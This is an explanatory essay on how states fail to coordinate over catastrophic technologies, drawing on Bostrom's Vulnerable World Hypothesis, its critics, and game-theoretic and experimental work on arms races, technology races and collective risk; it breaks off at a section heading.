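# Global governance capacity: preventing coordination failures between states over the gravest technological risks

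## What global governance capacity is and why it is said to be missing

Global governance capacity is the ability to reliably solve very high-stakes coordination problems between states, even when national interests favour defection. A state defects when it serves itself at the expense of others, for example by racing for a weapon, cheating on a treaty, refusing to join one or withdrawing from it. States cooperate on postal services and air traffic, where they would gain little by defecting. Cooperation is hard when a government believes its security depends on taking an action, even though every government would be better off if none took it.

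In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the world lacks global governance capacity, which could be disastrous. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

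### The hypothesis and the semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately set the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to far more surveillance and far stronger central authority. Someone who dislikes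 both might still accept them to prevent a nuclear holocaust.

Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, meaning it has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are involved. Third, actors have varied motives. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

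States are said to lack a "reliable" capacity because they sometimes solve hard problems together, but nobody can count on them to do so when the stakes are highest. Bostrom mentions one success, the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He also gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they lived under the threat of annihilation, but their arsenals still grew to a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

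### Four kinds of vulnerability

How much the missing capacity matters depends on the kind of black ball. Bostrom's typology has four, and they call for different remedies.

Type 2a, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, bears most directly on relations between states. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, in large part because an attacker could not expect to find their missile submarines. Bostrom supposes instead that submarines were easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroyed other warheads over a much wider radius, and that nobody could detect a missile launch in time to answer it. Whoever struck first would survive more or less unharmed, so each government would have reason to strike first for fear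 that the other was about to. The scenario is less remote than it sounds, since Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that the United States could at one time identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

The remedy for type 2a vulnerabilities is global governance. Policing citizens more effectively doesn't help when the danger comes from states. It may even do harm, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its people. An effective world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal for use against any state that tried to rebuild. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once such an authority exists, so nearly all the difficulty is in creating one.

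In a type 2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He also imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. Here too the main remedy is global governance, because a state that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly might still decline to adopt one and free-ride on the efforts of others. Intensive policing is mostly unnecessary, because emissions take time to build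 up and governments can penalize polluters afterwards.

Type 1 is the reverse case. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Even if every government wanted to prevent its use, some people among billions would still use it to destroy cities. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably cope if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but probably not if the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. The first remedy is extreme preventive policing. Global governance is also needed if some states refuse to police, because with such a pathogen a single lax state endangers everyone.

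Type 0 covers catastrophes caused by bad luck. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. Twelve years earlier Edward Teller had raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the calculations that dismissed his worry happened to be right. Bostrom's pure example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Neither governance nor policing addresses the root cause, because by definition even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead. Better risk assessment might help, and governance would matter afterwards if a careful laboratory found the danger and somebody had to restrain the careless ones.

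The distinction between bad luck and coordination failure matters for technology races. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have tested anyway, for fear of a German bomb. Bostrom counts this as type 2a, treating the risk imposed on everyone else as the harm. He puts a race to build machine superintelligence in the same class. A leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take larger risks.

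### A narrow capacity, and the tasks it involves

The capacity Bostrom describes would prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate races to develop and deploy potential black-ball technologies, and manage the worst commons problems, in which everyone has reason to overuse something shared. An authority could do all of this and leave taxation, trade and migration to states, so his argument supports less than a world government in the usual sense.

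Bostrom also allows the capacity to come from powerful shared institutions or from one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He says the argument does not require fully legitimate means. But even a narrow remit can involve a great deal of power. Inspectors who must guarantee that nobody has hidden a bomb need extensive access inside a country, and a body that can overrule nuclear powers on one subject might try to do so on others. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but sets it aside.

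He says little about how anyone would build such a thing. The work divides into six tasks, and "safe first strike" shows why each is needed:

1. Diagnose the incentives. Two states that arm out of fear need a different remedy from two that arm for gain.
2. Choose a route: a dominant state, shared institutions or some mixture.
3. Decide. A body in which every nuclear power can block a ban will probably not pass one.
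4. Verify that the weapons are gone.
5. Enforce the rule against a state that cheats or never joined.
6. Act in time, since Bostrom doubts that states could improvise all this once a danger had become plain.

The vocabulary for these tasks comes largely from game theory and arms control.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | An outcome worse for every state than one they could have reached together | Everyone at a concert stands up to see better, and nobody sees better |
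| Defect | To take the action that serves one state at the others' expense | A driver passes a traffic jam on the hard shoulder |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A game in which defecting pays each side whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint | Two shops undercut each other until both earn less |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | A game in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will restrain itself | Two neighbours would both keep the noise down, provided each trusts the other to do it |
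| Free riding | Enjoying the benefit of others' restraint or effort without contributing | A listener enjoys donor-funded radio and never donates |
| Commitment problem | The inability of a state to bind its future self, so that others do not believe a promise both sides want | A customer offers to pay after the job; the decorator expects excuses and declines |
| Hegemonic route | One dominant state imposes or underwrites the rule | The flatmate who owns the flat sets the house rules |
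| Multilateral route | Many states create and obey a shared institution | The flatmates draw up a rota and keep to it |
| Self-enforcing agreement | An agreement that no party gains by leaving or breaking, given its own terms | Driving on the same side of the road as everyone else |
| Verification | The means by which parties check that others comply | Landlord and tenant go through the inventory together |
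| Transparency-security trade-off | The conflict between revealing enough to prove compliance and revealing so much that a rival gains a military advantage | A householder who shows a stranger every lock has also shown him how to get in |
| Breakout | A secret or sudden advance in breach of an agreement, made to gain a decisive lead | A cyclist sprints away from a group that had agreed to ride slowly |
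| Response window | The time a state has to act after a rival begins a breakout and before it is too late | The minutes between the smoke alarm and a blocked staircase |
| Threshold | A level of some activity beyond which catastrophe follows | The weight at which the ice on a pond gives way |

Game theorists often reserve the word "coordination" for situations like the assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Bostrom also uses it for prisoner's dilemmas. The difference matters because reassurance can solve an assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma.

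### Is the premise sound?

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the paper in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series in which small groups grow more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computers. In support, he cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg had looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear weapon were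 about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is a serious objection to worrying about type 1. It is much weaker against type 2a, where the actors are states with the money and the support teams. If anything, the progression to the hydrogen bomb supports Bostrom's position. A defender can add that "easy nukes" would not show up in any trend until somebody published the method. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) expects artificial superintelligence to lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies, which would make the historical record a poor guide. His forecast does not supply the data Hanson was asking for, however.

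Hanson also suspects that policy built on unlikely catastrophes will be bad, much as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. He notes that one can also imagine unlikely catastrophes that too much governance would cause. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the downsides of governance because he took them to be well known. Hanson thinks some are still undiscovered, and he later proposed one in *Will World Government Rot?*, that global institutions may decay as old software and empires do. Bostrom defends his argument as one consideration among several, to be weighted roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That fairly answers the charge of one-sidedness, but it gives policymakers little help because nobody knows the probability.

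Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and how dangerous each one is depends on what else exists at the time. Fire, for example, is a smaller problem in a city with fire engines. Even if a machine destroyed the world, that would not prove that destruction had been near-inevitable. Nielsen also describes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly view without arguing for it.

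Nielsen takes the vulnerable view seriously because past discoveries have surprised even experts. Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons man who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of thinly coated magnesium, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. The first chemist there to make oxygen and a spark could set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. He argues that similarly easy catastrophes could be possible on Earth without having happened yet, because natural processes produce arrangements of matter at random, whereas an engineer who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous one. These arguments make it reasonable to doubt that the world is friendly, but they come nowhere near establishing that a vulnerable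 world is "extremely likely".

Other critics accept the danger but question the remedy. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random, when researchers could map the space of possible technologies and find the dangerous regions in advance. He also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual by countering totalitarian ideologies. He offers both as additions to Bostrom's proposals. A good map would make dangers easier to anticipate, but in a type 2a case the states may all have the map and race anyway. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry that measures taken in the name of securing "humanity" may end up serving a hegemon's interests, and they treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where such thinking leads. Bostrom's willingness to accept a single dominant superpower makes their worry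 hard to dismiss.

The case for global governance capacity between states can be examined without waiting for a black ball, because the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War were already more than enough to devastate civilization. Estimates of how close the world came to nuclear war without that capacity differ enormously. Bostrom cites a study of near misses that puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding one below 50 per cent, and President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis alone had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. He also reports that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, think the probability was very low throughout. If they are right, states have so far handled their most dangerous technology tolerably well without the capacity that Bostrom finds missing.

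## Work out why states would defect

Diagnosis comes first among the six tasks because one government can build a weapon to dominate its neighbour while another builds the same weapon for fear of being dominated. Inspectors could reassure the frightened government, but they would do little to stop the ambitious one, though they could report on its progress.

### Bad luck or coordination failure

Some disasters involve no defection. Bostrom separates them from the rest with a thought experiment he calls "Castle Bravissimo", after the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which physicists overlooked a lithium reaction. Suppose a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the physicists of 1945 overlooked this just as easily. The first test would end life on Earth through bad luck, not rivalry, and the remedy would be better physics. Now suppose they knew of a 1 per cent chance of ignition and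 tested anyway for fear of a German bomb. They would presumably have waited if they could have coordinated with their rivals, so the disaster would be a coordination failure. Better physics would only have given them a more exact estimate of the risk.

The physicists' report on atmospheric ignition, dated 1946, after the Trinity test, found it unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction but still called further work "highly desirable". Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that Werner Heisenberg had raised the possibility with Hitler and that this may have cooled Hitler's interest in the bomb. If the account is right, the Americans expected Germany to ignore a risk that it was taking rather seriously.

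### The prisoner's dilemma and the limits of retaliation

Where coordination is the problem, the next step is to list each state's options and how it ranks the outcomes. If two states can each either hold back or race, there are four possible outcomes. Game theorists label a state's payoffs T (the temptation of racing alone), R (the reward for mutual restraint), P (the punishment when both race) and S (the sucker's payoff for holding back while the other races). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

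| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Reassurance does not help, because A would race even if it fully believed B's promise to hold back.

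An analyst can easily prejudge whether a state would defect by leaving out a possible outcome. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build after comparing three cases, in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built, but it left out the case in which neither built.

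Repetition can rescue cooperation. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other races, and then races for ever. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ). A state that defects gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

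δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this is 2/4, or 0.5, so a state that cares about next year at least half as much as this year has reason to keep the agreement. A tacit rule against shooting down spy satellites might survive this way, since each side knows that the other could shoot down its satellites in return.

If T rises to 50, representing a large and lasting lead for the first state to defect, the condition becomes 47/49, or about 0.96. Even a perfectly patient government would fail to meet it if it saw a 5 per cent chance each year that the arrangement would end for some other reason. If the first defection decides the whole contest, the condition no longer applies, because there is no later round in which the victim can retaliate. "Safe first strike" is the pure case. The designer must then reduce the gain from defecting, catch the defector before it finishes, or make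 sure that the victim survives. Missile submarines did the last of these in the Cold War, because they could survive a first strike and retaliate.

### When both sides share the catastrophe

Racing for a dangerous technology also risks a catastrophe that would harm everybody. Suppose each state would lose 30 in a catastrophe, and the probability of one is 10 per cent if one state races, 12 per cent if both do and zero if neither does. Each state then loses 3 on average when one races and 3.6 when both race. Subtracting these losses from the earlier payoffs produces an assurance game.

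| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2.6, −2.6 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because holding back alone would remove only two percentage points of risk, worth 0.6 to A, and would give up a payoff of 1. A's choice therefore depends on the probability p that it assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 6p − 3 from holding back and 4.6p − 2.6 from racing, so A holds back when p is above about 0.29.

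That is not a demanding level of trust, but the result depends on how dangerous A thinks the race is. Lower the believed risks to 2 per cent and 2.4 per cent. Racing alone is now worth 4.4 against 3 for mutual restraint, racing against a racer is worth 0.28 against −0.6, and the prisoner's dilemma is back. If a second racer always adds a fifth to the risk, the change comes when the risk from a single racer passes about 6.7 per cent. Above about 16.7 per cent, each state would hold back whatever the other did. (These figures let the winner keep its prize after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe destroyed the prize too, restraint would look better still.)

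Two states with identical interests can therefore fail to cooperate because they read the evidence differently. If A believes the higher risks and B the lower, B races whatever A does. A expects this and races too, although by its own estimate it ends up with −2.6 instead of 3. B's optimism is enough to defeat the agreement, however trusting A is. Evidence about the danger that both governments accept might help. Experiments on uncertain thresholds, in which players do not know how much restraint will avert disaster, test how people behave in a similar position.

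### The security dilemma

Cooperation is often difficult even in an assurance game, where both sides want the same outcome. Jervis explains this with the security dilemma. A householder can bar his windows without threatening his neighbours, but many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid coasts and cut off colonies. Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat their own navy posed to German trade and colonies.

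The dilemma is worst when a state would not survive being wrong about its rival. If the payoff for restraint against a racer in the assurance game above falls from −3 to −13, A must be about 91 per cent sure of B before it holds back, up from 29. Jervis's example is Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. By then Austria would have been in grave danger, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states.

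The remedies depend on why states would defect. States that can absorb a surprise have less reason to move first, which is why some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. Inspection gives states warning of a defection. Splitting one large exchange into many small ones limits what a state can gain by cheating at each step.

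Recognizing a security dilemma from outside is harder. The usual sign is that each side's arming follows the other's and each calls its own defensive, but an aggressor would say the same. Governments have erred in both directions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate hearing that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them, which treated a Soviet objection as proof of guilt. In the 1930s British governments made the opposite mistake when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Offering equal, inspected limits is a better test, since a government that arms out of fear should want them. But even a fearful government might refuse because the inspectors would learn too much.

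### Promises that a state cannot make

Two governments may trust each other completely today and still fail to agree, because neither can guarantee what its successors will do or what it will want once it is stronger. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gives this as one reason wars recur despite their costs: states may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the argument further, attributing the danger to large, rapid shifts of power.

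Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for two years. The stronger state would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but only 0.1 next year, when its rival will have a new weapon. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the winner would take everything from then on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining state and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the rising one, so both would do better with a peaceful division of 155 to 45. But the declining state can collect at most 100 this year, so the rising state would have to hand over another 55 next year. That would leave the rising state with 45, when it could get 80 by fighting. The declining state expects it to refuse, and so attacks now. If the declining state's chance of victory fell only to 0.7, the rising state would expect just 20 from a war next year and could keep its promise.

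Neither state in this example is greedy, misinformed or mistaken about the other's present intentions. The sign of this problem is talk of a closing window, with officials saying they can live with the rival as it is but not as it will soon be. Goodwill visits and hotlines do not address the problem, but slowing the shift in power does, as does any arrangement that the rising state could not undo later.

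### Hard bargaining, and groups at home

Trying to choose the right two-by-two game may be a mistake. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that such games are bad models of what leaders face, because there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty. States must agree on one before they can enforce it, and no two-by-two game represents that problem well. He also doubts that analysts can say which game a case resembles, since most of the argument goes into deciding what the states' preferences are. A payoff matrix is therefore not enough on its own, but it can still help explain enforcement, which Fearon himself models as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

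Fearon's main result concerns δ, the weight a state puts on the future. A high δ makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms more valuable, so states hold out for them. Suppose an agreement yields 10 a year, and a state can take an even share of 5 a year from now on, or wait a year and get 5.5 a year after that. Waiting is better if δ × 5.5 exceeds 5, so if δ is above about 0.91. With the first set of payoffs above, enforcement needed a δ of only 0.5, so states with a δ between 0.5 and 0.91 can keep an agreement and have no reason to delay it. Above 0.91 they can still keep one, but they may take years to sign it. Fearon thinks this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the older theory, in which valuing the future more only helps states cooperate.

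A more frightening catastrophe does not always make bargaining easier either. If the common loss is again 30, but one racer brings a 5 per cent risk and two bring 15 per cent, each state would now rather race alone than have both hold back (3.5 against 3). But it would rather give way than race if the other races (−1.5 against −3.5). This is the game of Chicken, and each side's best tactic is to convince the other that it will race regardless. Jervis observes that anyone who can credibly threaten to wreck a valued arrangement can exploit partners who need it, as de Gaulle did by threatening to break up the Common Market.

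Sometimes domestic politics leads a state to defect. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader must reach a deal abroad that enough people at home will ratify. A leader who signs in good faith and then loses the ratification vote has defected involuntarily. Some domestic groups also profit from the race itself. Jervis notes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms desirable for their own sake.

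If a race continues after the foreign reason for it has gone, that is a sign of a domestic cause. Many Manhattan Project scientists had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Such evidence is suggestive at best, since governments can usually find a new foreign reason. The remedy is to change who gains at home, for instance by compensating the firms and services that would lose contracts, or to bring the people who must ratify a deal into the talks early.

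### Whose effort counts

When many states are involved, each state's incentive to defect also depends on how their efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished several kinds of problem on this basis, including the following three.

In an *aggregate-effort* problem, the outcome depends on the sum of all states' efforts. Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard case. Each state has an incentive to free-ride because it bears the whole cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. This is why models of treaty participation focus on the decision to join. The incentive to free-ride is much weaker when a state keeps more of the benefit. States have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, and the political economist Todd Sandler attributed this to states keeping a larger share of the benefit when they cut their own sulphur.

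In a *weakest-link* problem, the least careful participant determines the outcome for everyone. One example is preventing the escape of an engineered pathogen, which could come from any laboratory. Laboratory escapes have some precedent, since genetic evidence suggests that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably came from a research laboratory. If each of 190 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its laboratories safe, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 15 per cent. A state that fails may not be free riding. The weakest state often wants to do its part but lacks the money or staff, so helping it is likely to achieve more than punishing it.

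In a *single-best-effort* problem, one success is enough. If a new pathogen escaped, one effective vaccine could protect the whole world, provided that others could obtain it. A state that expects to suffer badly may pay for the vaccine alone. But when several states are capable of developing it, each may wait for another to do so.

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, may be so cheap that one country could do it for everybody. The country that wants the most cooling would then set the temperature for the rest, which the economist Martin Weitzman called a "free driver" problem. If three countries want half a degree, one degree and two degrees of cooling, all three get two. The danger is that one country does too much rather than too little, so subsidies and appeals to do more would be the wrong remedy. The other countries need some way to restrain the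 one that wants the most cooling.

### Races, and what rivals know about each other

Formal models of technology races combine several of these causes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though they say the model also fits other technologies. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 in a disaster, where e stands for enmity.

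When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises, and it increases with μ, because a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

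The authors also solve the cases in which each team knows only its own capability (private information) and in which everyone knows everyone's (public information). Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
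| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Unexpectedly, the race is safest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Public information is more dangerous than private information in the first row and less dangerous in the second. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the runner-up is close. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. This is common when there are few teams and skill matters little, and rare otherwise. At high μ, adding teams can even make a race with private information safer.

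In this model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest between two states in which luck plays a part. A parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 73 per cent if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states have more to gain by sacrificing safety for a lead.

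Decisiveness also determines whether public information about capabilities raises or lowers risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are closely matched race to the bottom on safety. In the main illustration, with high enmity (0.9) and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information until m reaches 6, and more dangerous beyond that. So openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and may do harm near the end. Risk also rises if the loser runs dangerous tests too, since each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own caution.

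The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the argument are less convincing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had over 1,000 such missiles by 1965, and a mistaken belief that it was behind can hardly explain a build-up that continued after it discovered its lead. Their example of a close race that secrecy kept safe is South Africa's nuclear programme, but South Africa was decades behind the superpowers whose reaction it feared.

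In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. So a designer should worry most about a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard may agree to give up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, and under some conditions such a pact is self-enforcing.

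These models are not a case against inspection, because they concern what rivals know about each other's capability when no agreement exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because each state can then make its restraint depend on what the other does. An inspector who can confirm that a rival has stopped, without revealing how close it had come, would reassure the other state and avoid the race to the bottom.

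### Matching the remedy to the cause

Most real cases have more than one cause, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a longer-lasting treaty is easier to enforce but gives its members more reason to haggle over its terms.

| Cause | Sign | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Fully coordinated actors would have gone ahead anyway | Better risk assessment |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | Each side would race even if sure of the other's restraint, but can retaliate later | Monitoring and conditional retaliation |
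| Prisoner's dilemma, decided by the first defection | No later round in which to retaliate | Early detection, a smaller prize, protection for the victim |
| Security dilemma | Each side would accept equal, inspected limits | Inspection, small steps, defences that threaten nobody |
| Disagreement about the risk | States with similar interests give very different estimates of the danger | Joint research and evidence that both accept |
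| Commitment problem | Talk of a closing window; fear of the rival's future strength | Slower shifts in power; steps that are hard to reverse |
| Hard bargaining | Everyone wants an agreement but not the same one | Deadlines, side payments, simple formulas for sharing costs |
| Domestic groups | The race outlives its foreign justification, or ratification fails | Compensation at home; early involvement of those who must ratify |
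| Aggregate effort | States praise the goal and leave the cost to others | Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out |
| Weakest link | One careless or poor state endangers all | Money, training and minimum standards |
| Single best effort | Several states could act and each waits | An agreed leader and shared funding |
| Free driver | One state can cheaply act for all and wants more than the others | A collective limit on unilateral action |

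## Find out how uncertainty about the danger affects cooperation

The assurance game in the last section assumed that governments knew how much damage a shared catastrophe would do and the threshold at which some activity would trigger it. In practice, they may be uncertain about either. Economists and psychologists have tested the effects of both uncertainties in laboratory experiments, mostly with climate change in mind. Uncertainty about the size of the damage has little effect on cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold can make cooperation collapse.

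### A shared loss and a known target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which much of this research builds. Six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every student puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to the others. If the account holds at least €120 at the end (€20 each if shared equally), the students keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they lose it all with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

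| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected payoff if everyone gives nothing | Payoff if everyone gives €20 | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 per cent, the students did better by keeping their money, so those results are not evidence of failed cooperation. At 50 per cent, keeping the money and contributing to the target were worth the same. The target was clearly worth meeting only at 90 per cent, and half the groups still missed it.

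Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributes this mainly to the ban on communication, and works out what would happen if the players could sign a treaty. For simplicity, he has them pay once instead of over ten rounds. Suppose all six sign and agree to pay €20 each, but one then drops out. If the group misses the target, the outsider can expect to keep only €4, so it would pay up to €36 to prevent that. The other five can give €84 in total and leave the outsider to pay the remaining €36. They keep €23.20 each, and the outsider keeps €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept by staying in. Nobody gains by leaving, so the treaty is self-enforcing.

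The argument requires the outsider to believe that the five will give exactly €84. Barrett justifies this by the legal principle that treaties bind their parties, though a government might reasonably doubt that. But evidence supports the point about communication. When Tavoni and colleagues let players in a similar game announce non-binding pledges, groups were much more likely to avoid the loss.

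Barrett generalizes the result. When everyone knows where the threshold is, and crossing it would cost each country far more than avoiding it, each country will do its share if the others do theirs, because its own shortfall would bring on the catastrophe. This is an assurance game, in which a treaty only has to help countries settle on the outcome they all prefer. In his words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". When avoiding the catastrophe costs nearly as much as suffering it, he finds that treaties typically achieve only modest cuts.

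### Uncertain damage and an uncertain threshold

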